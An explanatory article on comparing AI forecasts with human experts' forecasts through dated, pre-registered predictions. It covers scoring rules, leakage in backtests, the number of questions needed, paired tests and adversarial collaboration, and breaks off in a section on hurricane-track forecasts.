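# Settling disagreements between AI and human experts with predictions recorded in advance

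## What it means to settle a disagreement by recorded predictions

A registered prediction is a forecast entered in a dated, unalterable record, with rules for judging it, before anyone knows the outcome. Two parties who disagree can each register one, wait for the event and score both forecasts against the outcome. Meteorologists have scored forecasts for decades. The practice now has a new use, because AI systems often reach different answers from human experts on questions whose answers will later become known.

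Suppose a company is about to test a new heart drug in a large trial. An AI system puts the chance of success at 70%, and a panel of cardiologists puts it at 50%. Both can give pages of good-sounding reasons, and a reader without medical training has little way of telling which are better. The columnist Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are both good at plausible self-justification. When a forecast can turn out wrong, the reader can also check it against what happens.

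### What each side writes down

The two sides first agree on what "success" means. It could mean that the drug beats a placebo on the trial's main measure, or that regulators approve it, and a 70% chance of one does not contradict a 50% chance of the other. Once they have agreed on a question, each side records its prediction.

| | AI system | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will the trial's main analysis, out by 30 June 2028, show fewer deaths and hospital admissions on the drug than on placebo, at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p below 0.05)? | The same |
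| Probability of yes | 70% | 50% |
| Date of record | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Information available | Research papers and the trial's protocol, up to 28 February 2027 | The same, and no interim results |
| Source of the forecast | One named model version, the full prompt, the median of ten runs | Twelve named members, the median of their private votes |
| Who resolves it | A statistician with no tie to either side | The same |
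| Awkward cases | An early stop for harm or lack of effect counts as no; a stop for lack of money voids the question | The same |

Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, under rules that both sides fixed in advance. Loose wording can do as much damage as a bad forecast. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a small trial in which two AI forecasting services estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%. A skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question, so the wording alone changed her answer by more than the difference between the two services.

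The line about information matters because an AI system may find the experts' forecast and copy it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, where human probabilities have been posted for months, so a claim to "match human performance" on them may be circular. In the example, both records should be final before either side sees the other's. The model version also needs care, because a developer can replace a model overnight, and the same model can return different probabilities on repeated runs.

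### Making the record tamper-proof

The simplest safeguard is a public registry, a third party's website that shows the date each entry arrived and keeps every earlier version. But sometimes a forecast has to stay secret for a while. If the panel's 50% forecast became public, patients might hesitate to enrol in the trial it was about.

A cryptographic hash avoids this problem. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document. The panel writes its forecast, computes the string and publishes only that, somewhere that records the date. After the trial it publishes the document, and anyone can run the function again to check that the strings match. A short forecast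 also needs a long random string at the end of the document, because otherwise a rival could guess the rest of the text and hash it with each of the 101 whole percentages until one matched.

In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), researchers sealed forecasts of when market bubbles would end and set 1 May 2010 as the day for opening them. They also promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong. Hashing alone would not stop a forecaster from sealing one document that predicts success and another that predicts failure, then opening only the one that came true. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) insisted that a trusted third party document the date as well.

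A weak hash function can let a forecaster fake a prediction. The Cryptopals programming exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* describes a forecaster who publishes a hash before the baseball season, waits for all 2,430 results, and then builds a document that contains them and has the same hash.

### Scoring the two forecasts

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives each probability a score. The oldest rule in common use comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* by Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. He wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", which meant issuing the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given to yes and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score for several questions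 is the average, and lower is better.

If the trial succeeds, the AI system scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the panel (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it fails, the AI system scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the panel 0.5² = 0.25. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on "no", which doubles all these figures. Published Brier scores come in both versions.)

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this definition, higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Some authors flip the sign, and according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats lower scores as better.

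| | AI system (70%) | Expert panel (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, trial succeeds | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, trial fails | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Log score, trial succeeds | −0.36 | −0.69 |
| Log score, trial fails | −1.20 | −0.69 |

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gave the trial a 99% chance and saw it fail would get a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of −4.6. At 100%, the Brier score would be 1 and the log score would be minus infinity, which no later successes could offset.

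Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than her real belief, and *strictly proper* if she would always expect a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

Suppose the AI system estimates a 70% chance that the trial will succeed, but its developers are tempted to file 90% to look bolder. Filing 90% gives a Brier score of 0.01 if the trial succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Filing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *r* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero only when *r* equals *q*.

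Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability of *r*, her expected score is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which is highest at *r* = 1. She therefore expects 0.58 if she reports her real belief and 0.70 if she claims to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery give this linear score as an example of a rule that is intuitively appealing but improper.

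However, a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only when competitors want the best average score, and a prize for first place can undo that incentive. Paleka and colleagues point out that a competitor who only wants to come first may do best by treating one guess about an election as certain and basing all related forecasts on it. This strategy beats every honest entrant half the time and fails badly the rest of the time.

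A single result also depends heavily on luck. If 70% is exactly the right probability, the AI system's expected advantage over the panel is only 0.04, but one trial puts it either 0.16 ahead or 0.24 behind. The panel would score better three times in ten despite having the worse forecast, so a real test needs many questions.

### Why the date matters

In a prospective test, every forecast comes before the outcome exists, or at least before anyone involved knows it. Many questions about drug trials would take years to resolve this way. A retrospective test, which AI researchers call backtesting, is faster because the AI system can be asked about a few hundred trials that have already finished and scored the same day. However, Paleka and colleagues found several ways for answers to leak into backtests, and they regard forecasts on unresolved questions as the gold standard.

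Most obviously, a language model may have learned the results of old trials from its training text. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not help, because models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a guideline and the model's release date as the safe limit. Search tools can also reveal later information. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a web search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020, it returned results about American politics, an association that arose from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

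Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Someone testing a forecaster in 2025 might reuse a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another. A set of old drug trials from medical journals would have a related flaw, since failed trials are published less often than successful ones.

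Even partial leakage can greatly improve an AI system's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a shift from the forecast the system would have made without it towards the true outcome. For example, a system might have given a 70% chance of success to a trial that did succeed. If a half-remembered news item moves that forecast halfway to certainty, to 85%, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, which is three quarters of the improvement the system would get from knowing the outcome.

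The scores don't reliably reveal the problem either. The usual check compares a model's results before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that memory helps only before. Zhang and Stadie applied a before-and-after comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still showed the pattern that this check treats as a sign of leakage, because a model legitimately knows more about the months close to its cutoff. In their view, a tester can still correct a backtest by estimating the leakage and subtracting it, given a reliable cutoff date or a comparable model known to be free of leakage. But this correction rests on assumptions that a prospective test does not need.

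Human experts have similar faults. After a success, a cardiologist may sincerely remember having been more hopeful than she was. Selective reporting is harder to spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. The same problem arises when a developer tries twenty versions of an AI system on old trials and reports the best one. In earthquake forecasting, gains on past data have disappeared in a prospective test.

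### Prediction and accommodation

Those are practical reasons for wanting the forecast first, but there may also be a reason of principle. Philosophers have long disputed whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. They call the second case accommodation.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then lists the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both assert the same sequence on the same evidence, yet most people would give the first person's prediction for the hundredth toss a probability of about one half and the second person's a probability near one. Guesswork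 would produce 99 correct predictions about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method.

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis gains no extra support from being proposed before the data are seen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it. On his account, all the support comes from that ground and the fit with the data, so a mere guess is no better supported for having been made early.

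For the drug trial, the two positions are closer than they sound. Maher treats successful advance prediction as evidence that a method is reliable, and he grants that once we are certain how reliable the method is, it no longer matters whether the prediction came before the result. Nobody has that certainty about either side here. An outsider cannot inspect the cardiologists' judgment or the workings of a large neural network well enough to know how far to trust either, and so has to rely on the record of forecasts.

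Dellsén (2025) observes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that scientists who have committed to a prediction have a motive to bend the data towards it, while those who fit a theory to existing data do not. This drawback of prediction is a good argument for the independent statistician in the table.

### Tetlock and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this kind of test to experts. According to Harford, he noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about nearly everything, and he wondered how much their expertise helped them. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock then helped to found the Good Judgment Project, which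 took part in a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency and gave extra attention to its most accurate volunteers. He called them superforecasters, meaning people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters have since become a standard human benchmark for AI forecasters, but they are generalists, so beating them does not show that an AI can beat a panel of cardiologists at forecasts about a heart drug.

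### Disagreements out of reach

Recorded predictions can't settle a dispute in which both sides predict the same outcomes. The AI system and the panel might agree on how many deaths the drug would prevent and what it would cost, but still disagree about whether a health service should pay for it, which no trial result could settle. For such cases, Astral Codex Ten proposes that an AI system forecast what would follow from each choice and that people decide which future they prefer.

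Other claims have no observable consequence. If the panel says the drug "works in principle" but can blame any failure on the dose or the patients, it has no prediction to record. Karl Popper made this complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history, which he thought could explain whatever happened. Recorded predictions also can't settle whether the AI system "really understands" cardiology if everyone expects the same answers from it.

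Disagreements about cause and effect are hard to settle with recorded predictions. Suppose the two sides forecast whether the trial will succeed *if* the company doubles the dose. Companies may double a dose because early results were weak, so a low forecast might reflect those results rather than the effect of the higher dose. Astral Codex Ten argues that no resolution rule for this kind of conditional question can capture the causal claim people have in mind. Assigning the dose at random would capture it, but that takes an experiment.

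Comparing a forecast with the result also tests only the number, not the reasons behind it. If the AI system and the panel had both put the chance at 70%, one because of the drug's chemistry and the other because hospital admissions are an easy measure to improve, no result of this trial could have favoured either. They would need another question, on which the two reasons lead to different forecasts.

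## How to design a test that separates the two sides

When an AI system gives a heart-drug trial a 70% chance of success and cardiologists give it 50%, the result of that one trial can't show which forecast was better. If the two sides agree to forecast a series of trials, they have to decide which trials to include, how many they need and what each side will concede if it loses.

### Choosing the questions

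If both sides give a trial a 60% chance of success, they get the same score whatever happens. So if they give the same forecasts on 180 of 200 questions, only the other 20 can separate them. Including the 180 in the average shrinks a lead of 0.04 on those 20 questions to 0.004 over all 200.

The test needs questions on which the two sides give clearly different probabilities. To find these, each side could privately send forecasts on several hundred trials to an independent organiser, who keeps every trial on which the forecasts differ by at least 20 percentage points. The organiser should announce this rule before seeing any forecasts. Otherwise she could pick the disputed trials that suit one side, perhaps without meaning to.

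*Active inference and artificial reasoning* illustrates how much the choice of test can matter with a simulation in which an artificial agent had to work out which of several rules explained what it observed. The agent settled on one rule when it chose each test for the information it expected to gain, but after 32 trials with randomly chosen tests, it had almost no evidence for its leading rule over the others.

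A test of disputed questions says little about the trials on which the two sides agree. They could both be badly wrong about those.

### What one question is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability one side gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other side gave to them. If the heart-drug trial succeeds, the ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 in the AI system's favour. If it fails, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which favours the panel. Over several independent questions, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of each ratio is the difference between the two sides' log scores.

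Now suppose that one side is right. The event really has probability *p*, that side says *p*, and the other side says *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the side that is right gains ln(*p*/*q*). With probability 1 − *p* it doesn't happen, and the gain is ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). One of these two gains is negative, but the average is positive whenever *p* and *q* differ:

Expected gain per question = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

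Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy. *The Connection between Bayesian Inference and Information Theory for Model Selection* explains how it can also help researchers judge how useful a planned experiment would be.

If the correct probability is 70% and the other side says 50%, the expected gain in the log likelihood ratio is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082 per question. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0, and the expected total reaches that level after about 36 independent questions. If the correct probability is 90% instead, the expected gain is about 0.368 per question, and about 8 questions are enough.

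If the evidence favors one side by 20 to 1, a reader who started with no preference would be about 95% sure that side is right. This assumes that one of the two sides is exactly right.

### Why a conventional test needs more

Most researchers would run a significance test on the average difference in Brier scores. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, compares forecasters by their expected scores. The part of the expected score due to chance is the same for everyone and cancels out, so a forecaster who gives the true probability *p* has an expected score (*p* − *q*)² lower, and therefore better, than one who says *q*. If the true probability is 70% and the other forecaster says 50%, the difference is 0.04.

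Chance swamps a lead of that size on any single question, where the score difference (0.16 ahead or 0.24 behind) has a standard deviation of about 0.183. By convention, a test should declare a winner only 5% of the time when the two sides are equally good, and should detect a real lead of the expected size 80% of the time. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which gives

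Number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165

If the panel is right, the test needs about 196 questions, because outcomes vary more when the true probability is 50%.

The number of questions needed is much higher than 36, partly because 36 questions produce a ratio of 20 to 1 only on average, and roughly half of all such tests would fall short of it by chance. Reaching 20 to 1 in four tests out of five would take about 70 questions.

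The other reason is that the two methods make different comparisons. The likelihood ratio compares only 70% with 50%. The conventional test checks whether the two sides' average scores differ, and those averages would be equal if the true probability were 60%. The AI system's supporters therefore have to show that the true probability is above 60%, which is only half as far from 70% as the panel's forecast of 50%. A conventional test against 50% would need only about 47 questions.

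| Side that is right says | Other side says | Expected log-score gain | Questions for an expected 20 to 1 | Expected Brier lead | Questions for a conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.005 | about 600 | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | about 150 | 0.01 | about 750 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | about 36 | 0.04 | about 165 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | about 8 | 0.16 | about 18 |

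People seldom have good grounds for believing that one side must be exactly right, so the last column is the safer guide for planning.

*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, used simulations to compare a perfect forecaster, who always gave the true probability, with imperfect ones. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

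*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The two usually gave similar probabilities. The odds were better by somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score, and that lead became clear only after about 10,000 games.

The two sides also need to choose one main score in advance, because the Brier and log scores can disagree about the winner. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) objects that the Brier score can favour a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% over one who gave it 55%. For example, if a question has three possible answers and the first is correct, a forecast of 50%, 25% and 25% gets a Brier score of 0.375, while a forecast of 55%, 45% and 0% gets 0.405. Lower Brier scores are better, so the first forecaster wins. The log score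 depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so it favours the second.

### The winner may still be wrong

Suppose the AI system forecasts a 70% chance of success and the panel forecasts 50%. If the true chance is 60%, each is 10 points out. Their expected Brier scores are then equal, and asking more questions will not separate them. On the log score, the break-even point is slightly higher, at 60.3%. If the true chance is 65%, the AI system would win in the long run, even though its forecast is 5 points too high. At 95% it would win easily, even though its forecast is 25 points too low.

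The test shows which side is more accurate, but both could still be far from the truth. A simple check is to take all the trials the AI system gave about a 70% chance of success and count how many succeeded. If 95 in every 100 did, its forecasts need correcting even if it beat the panel. It also helps to include a third forecast, such as the historical success rate for similar drugs. If that forecast beats both sides, neither has shown much skill at predicting these trials.

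With many entrants, the top score is a poor guide to skill. Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker contestants happened to err toward the actual outcome on many questions. Aldous notes that his model ignores real contestants' tendency to make the same mistakes. The result is still a good reason for an AI developer to name one system in advance instead of entering many and reporting the best.

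### Giving both sides the same questions

In a paired comparison, both sides answer every question, and the analyst uses the difference between their scores on each one. Much of the luck then cancels out, because a surprising result usually worsens both sides' scores.

Having both sides forecast the same trials can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose each trial in a group has a 90% chance of success, and the AI system forecasts 90% while the panel forecasts 70%. A conventional test needs about 71 trials if both sides forecast the same ones, but about 353 per side if each forecasts a separate set.

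Some judgments are only yes or no, such as whether a heart scan shows a blocked artery. Suppose a cardiologist and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 scans. Both are right on 900 and both are wrong on 40. They disagree on the other 60, where the AI system is right on 40 and the cardiologist on 20. Overall, the AI system is right on 94% of the scans and the cardiologist on 92%.

McNemar's test ignores the 940 scans on which they were both right or both wrong. If the two were equally good, each should win about half of the other 60, like heads and tails. With *b* wins for one side and *c* for the other, the test statistic is

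*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

which here is 20/√60, or about 2.6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. An analyst who wrongly treated the two sets of readings as coming from different patients would get about 8% and might report no significant difference. *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to assess medical AI, describes McNemar's test as suitable for comparing two classifiers on the same data.

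When the two sides differ on only a few cases, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give an example in which doctors recorded whether 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, had a complete response before and after an extra round of treatment. Sixteen patients had a complete response only after the extra round, six had one only before it, and the other 139 did not change. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the "exact" version of the test, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.053, which is above it.

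Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the myeloma patients, it gives a p-value of 0.035. They checked 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of them. The exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The two sides should name the version of the test they will use before they see any results.

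Yes-or-no tests can need many cases because only disagreements count. *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, the protocol for a study of home brain-wave recording, assumed that in 10% of patients one method would lead to a referral or treatment that the other did not, and that the reverse would happen in 5%. It calculated that the study would need 468 patients, of whom only about 70 would distinguish the methods. Aldous calls counting right and wrong answers "extremely inefficient" as a way to compare forecasters, so asking for probabilities is better where possible.

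A single count of correct answers can also hide an important trade-off. An AI system might find more blocked arteries but also raise more false alarms. Running the test separately on patients with and without the disease shows both effects.

### Outcomes that rise and fall together

All the numbers so far apply only if the questions are independent. But ten of the heart-drug trials might test drugs that act in the same way. If that mechanism turns out to cause a safety problem, all ten could fail together. An AI system that overestimated one drug's chance of success would probably have overestimated the others' too.

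Suppose the questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information:

Effective number = total number / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide as much information as about 27 independent questions (100/3.7). A test that needs 165 independent questions would need about 610 questions grouped this way. If the correlation were 1, each group of ten would provide only as much information as a single question.

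Correlation between trials also distorts likelihood ratios. If two trials are certain to have the same result and both succeed, multiplying their ratios gives 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, but the correct ratio is still 1.4 because the second success added no information.

The best way to limit related outcomes is to spread the questions over many drugs, companies and years. Where some overlap is unavoidable, the analyst can add up the scores within each group of related questions and treat the group as a single observation. This avoids counting related results as independent evidence, but it makes the number of groups matter more than the number of questions.

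### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if an analyst checks the scores after each trial result and stops once one side has a significant lead. Even if the two sides are equally good, their scores fluctuate, and each extra check is another chance for a random lead to look significant. With five evenly spaced checks, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Lecture notes from the LTCC, a London teaching programme for mathematics doctoral students, also describe this problem. To keep the overall risk at 5%, an analyst who checks repeatedly must set the threshold for a significant lead above the usual 1.96 standard errors.

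The statistician Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of situation. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, he developed the theory for testing military equipment during the Second World War. The analyst updates the likelihood ratio after every result and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the two sides accept a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

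If the AI system predicts a 70% success rate and the panel predicts 50%, the likelihood ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure. Nine successes in a row would end the test in the AI system's favour, and six failures in a row would end it in the panel's. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 32 questions on average if the AI system is right. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 62. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

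That proof does not cover the case where both sides are wrong. If the true chance is about 60%, the ratio drifts up and down with no clear trend, the test takes about 50 questions on average, and each side is about equally likely to win. The two sides should therefore set a maximum number of questions and agree to call the result a draw if they reach it.

Choe and Ramdas offer an alternative that does not assume either side is right. Their method gives a range for the average score difference after each question, and with 95% confidence, every one of those ranges contains the true value. An analyst can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value at some point far more than 5% of the time. The new method's ranges are wider than ordinary intervals at any given moment. The method also works if the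 better side changes during the test, which could easily happen if a developer updates its AI system halfway through.

Early results can also mislead by favouring the more optimistic side. A question such as "Will regulators approve this drug by 2028?" can resolve as yes at any time, but often resolves as no only at the deadline, so the first results to arrive will contain too many yeses. Scoring questions in the order of their deadlines avoids this.

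### When the test finds no difference

A small test can easily miss a large difference, so "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good". If the AI system is right to forecast 70% where the panel forecasts 50%, a conventional test with 30 questions would detect its advantage only about one time in five. If such a test found the AI system ahead by 0.01 on the Brier score, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to +0.08. That range includes both the 0.04 lead expected if the AI system is right and an equally large lead for the panel.

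Supporters of an AI system can argue that it is good enough to replace or assist the experts by showing non-inferiority, which means that it is worse than the experts by no more than a margin fixed in advance. They succeed only if the entire confidence interval for the difference in performance stays within that margin. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol comparing a dental scanner with X-rays on the same teeth, set the margin at 5 percentage points.

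A non-inferior system can still be worse than the experts. If the confidence interval shows that the AI system finds between 1 and 3 percentage points fewer cases than the experts, and the margin is 5 points, the system is both significantly worse and non-inferior. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed cases cause and what the system saves. Doctors and patients who have weighed that harm against the savings should therefore set the margin before anyone sees the results.

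A test with a narrow margin needs many questions. Suppose the AI system always gives 70% and the panel 50%, and they are equally accurate because the true probability is 60%. Showing that the AI system's Brier score is no more than 0.02 worse than the panel's would take about 750 questions at the usual error rates.

### Blaming something else

The losing side can explain away the result of even a large, well-run test. The AI system's developers could say the model was sound but its search tool missed an important safety report. The cardiologists could say they were right about the drugs, but that the trials recruited younger patients than they had expected.

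The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) saw this problem in physics. A physicist can't test a hypothesis alone, because a prediction also depends on other parts of physics, including the theory behind the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but "where the error lies is just what the experiment does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*). Duhem limited this claim to physics. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later went further and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

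Blaming another assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, two of them guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from its predicted position. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but it did not exist. That time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein replaced it.

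The objection has less force when the dispute is about whose forecasts to use. A hospital would rely on the model, prompt and search tool together, so if the search tool often misses safety reports, that is a good reason to prefer the panel. The objection has more force when people want to learn from the result why one side was right, or whether an improved version would do better.

It is best for both sides to agree beforehand on what they will concede. The most ambitious attempt so far is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which brought together supporters of the two rival theories and a group of neutral researchers. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex, while global neuronal workspace theory gives a central role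 to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. The group registered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing each one, and the meaning of each result. Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

The design made it very hard for supporters of workspace theory to use a common excuse for a failed prediction, that the equipment was too weak. The theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. The burst was generally missing, but the same recordings showed a strong prefrontal response when the image first appeared. Integrated information theory also failed a central prediction, that activity at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image. Its supporters could more easily blame the equipment, because few of the electrodes inside patients' brains were in the relevant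 visual areas. For those recordings, likelihood ratios favoured "no effect" by between 1.15 and 4.9 to 1, and a ratio of 1.15 is almost no evidence.

Despite this preparation, Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that scientists routinely revise theories when new evidence arrives, so even projects that take years and cost millions may not eliminate any theory.

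The two camps had agreed how to judge each prediction but had no formula for combining the results into an overall verdict, which was part of the trouble. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes how a related project intends to fill that gap by registering every theory's predictions and comparing the theories with a single statistical method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the same project, adds that some theories need extra assumptions before they predict anything about a given experiment, so their supporters may have little confidence in the prediction. Probability forecasts deal with this well because a side that is unsure can say 55% and lose little if it is wrong.

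Agreements of this kind may not change the participants' minds. The psychologist Kahneman, who championed studies designed jointly by scientific opponents, said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, "People don't change their minds." In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 researchers from 13 such projects. About a third said that someone's beliefs had shifted, a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. No one said that the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and Isch and colleagues knew of no such project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Their sample probably left out the worst experiences, because it included only people who had finished or nearly finished a project.

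But an advance concession can still be useful to people outside the dispute. If the cardiologists have signed a statement of what would count against them, a hospital manager can hold them to it whether or not they feel persuaded. The researchers Isch and colleagues questioned recommended a written agreement, almost like a contract, and a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter hid from herself which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

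The agreement for the heart-drug forecasts could be short. If the AI system has a significantly better Brier score after 200 trials, the panel accepts that the company should use the AI system's forecasts by default when planning similar trials. If the panel does significantly better, the developers stop advertising the system as better than experts at this task. Any other result is a draw. Each side also lists in advance the only excuses it may use for a poor result, with a way to check each one. For example, if the search-tool log shows an outage on the day of a forecast, the arbiter will drop that question before anyone knows the trial's result.

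### Design checklist

- Write down the exact claim in dispute and the decision that depends on it.
- Collect forecasts privately, then keep every question on which the two sides differ by an agreed amount.
- Choose one main score and one forecast per side.
- Calculate the number of questions from the expected gap, and increase it if outcomes are likely to move together.
- Have both sides answer the same questions, and include a simple baseline forecast.
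- Fix the date or rule for stopping, and decide what counts as a draw.
- Set a non-inferiority margin if "about as good" would be a useful answer.
- Sign the concessions and the list of permitted excuses, and give them to a neutral arbiter before the first result arrives.

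## Hurricane tracks: an AI model against the official forecast

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a new forecast every six hours for each active tropical storm or hurricane in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The forecasts carry a date and time and stay in a public archive, so they work as registered predictions that anyone can check within five days. In 2025 the NHC's forecasters began using AI weather models in their daily work, and one of these, from Google DeepMind, proved competitive with the official forecasts.

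A conventional weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves physical equations to predict the weather. Google's model instead learned patterns from past weather and thousands of past storms. In FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross Hurricane Q&A focuses on AI forecasting capabilities*, the DeepMind scientist Ferran Alet says that a forecast used to take a supercomputer several hours and now takes about a minute. The model produces many possible tracks for each storm, together called an ensemble. The average of these tracks, listed in the NHC's records as GDMI, is compared with the official forecast.

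### Scoring a track forecast

After a storm ends, the NHC produces a "best track", its final estimate of the storm's position and strength over time. The track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position for the same time. Meteorologists measure it in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

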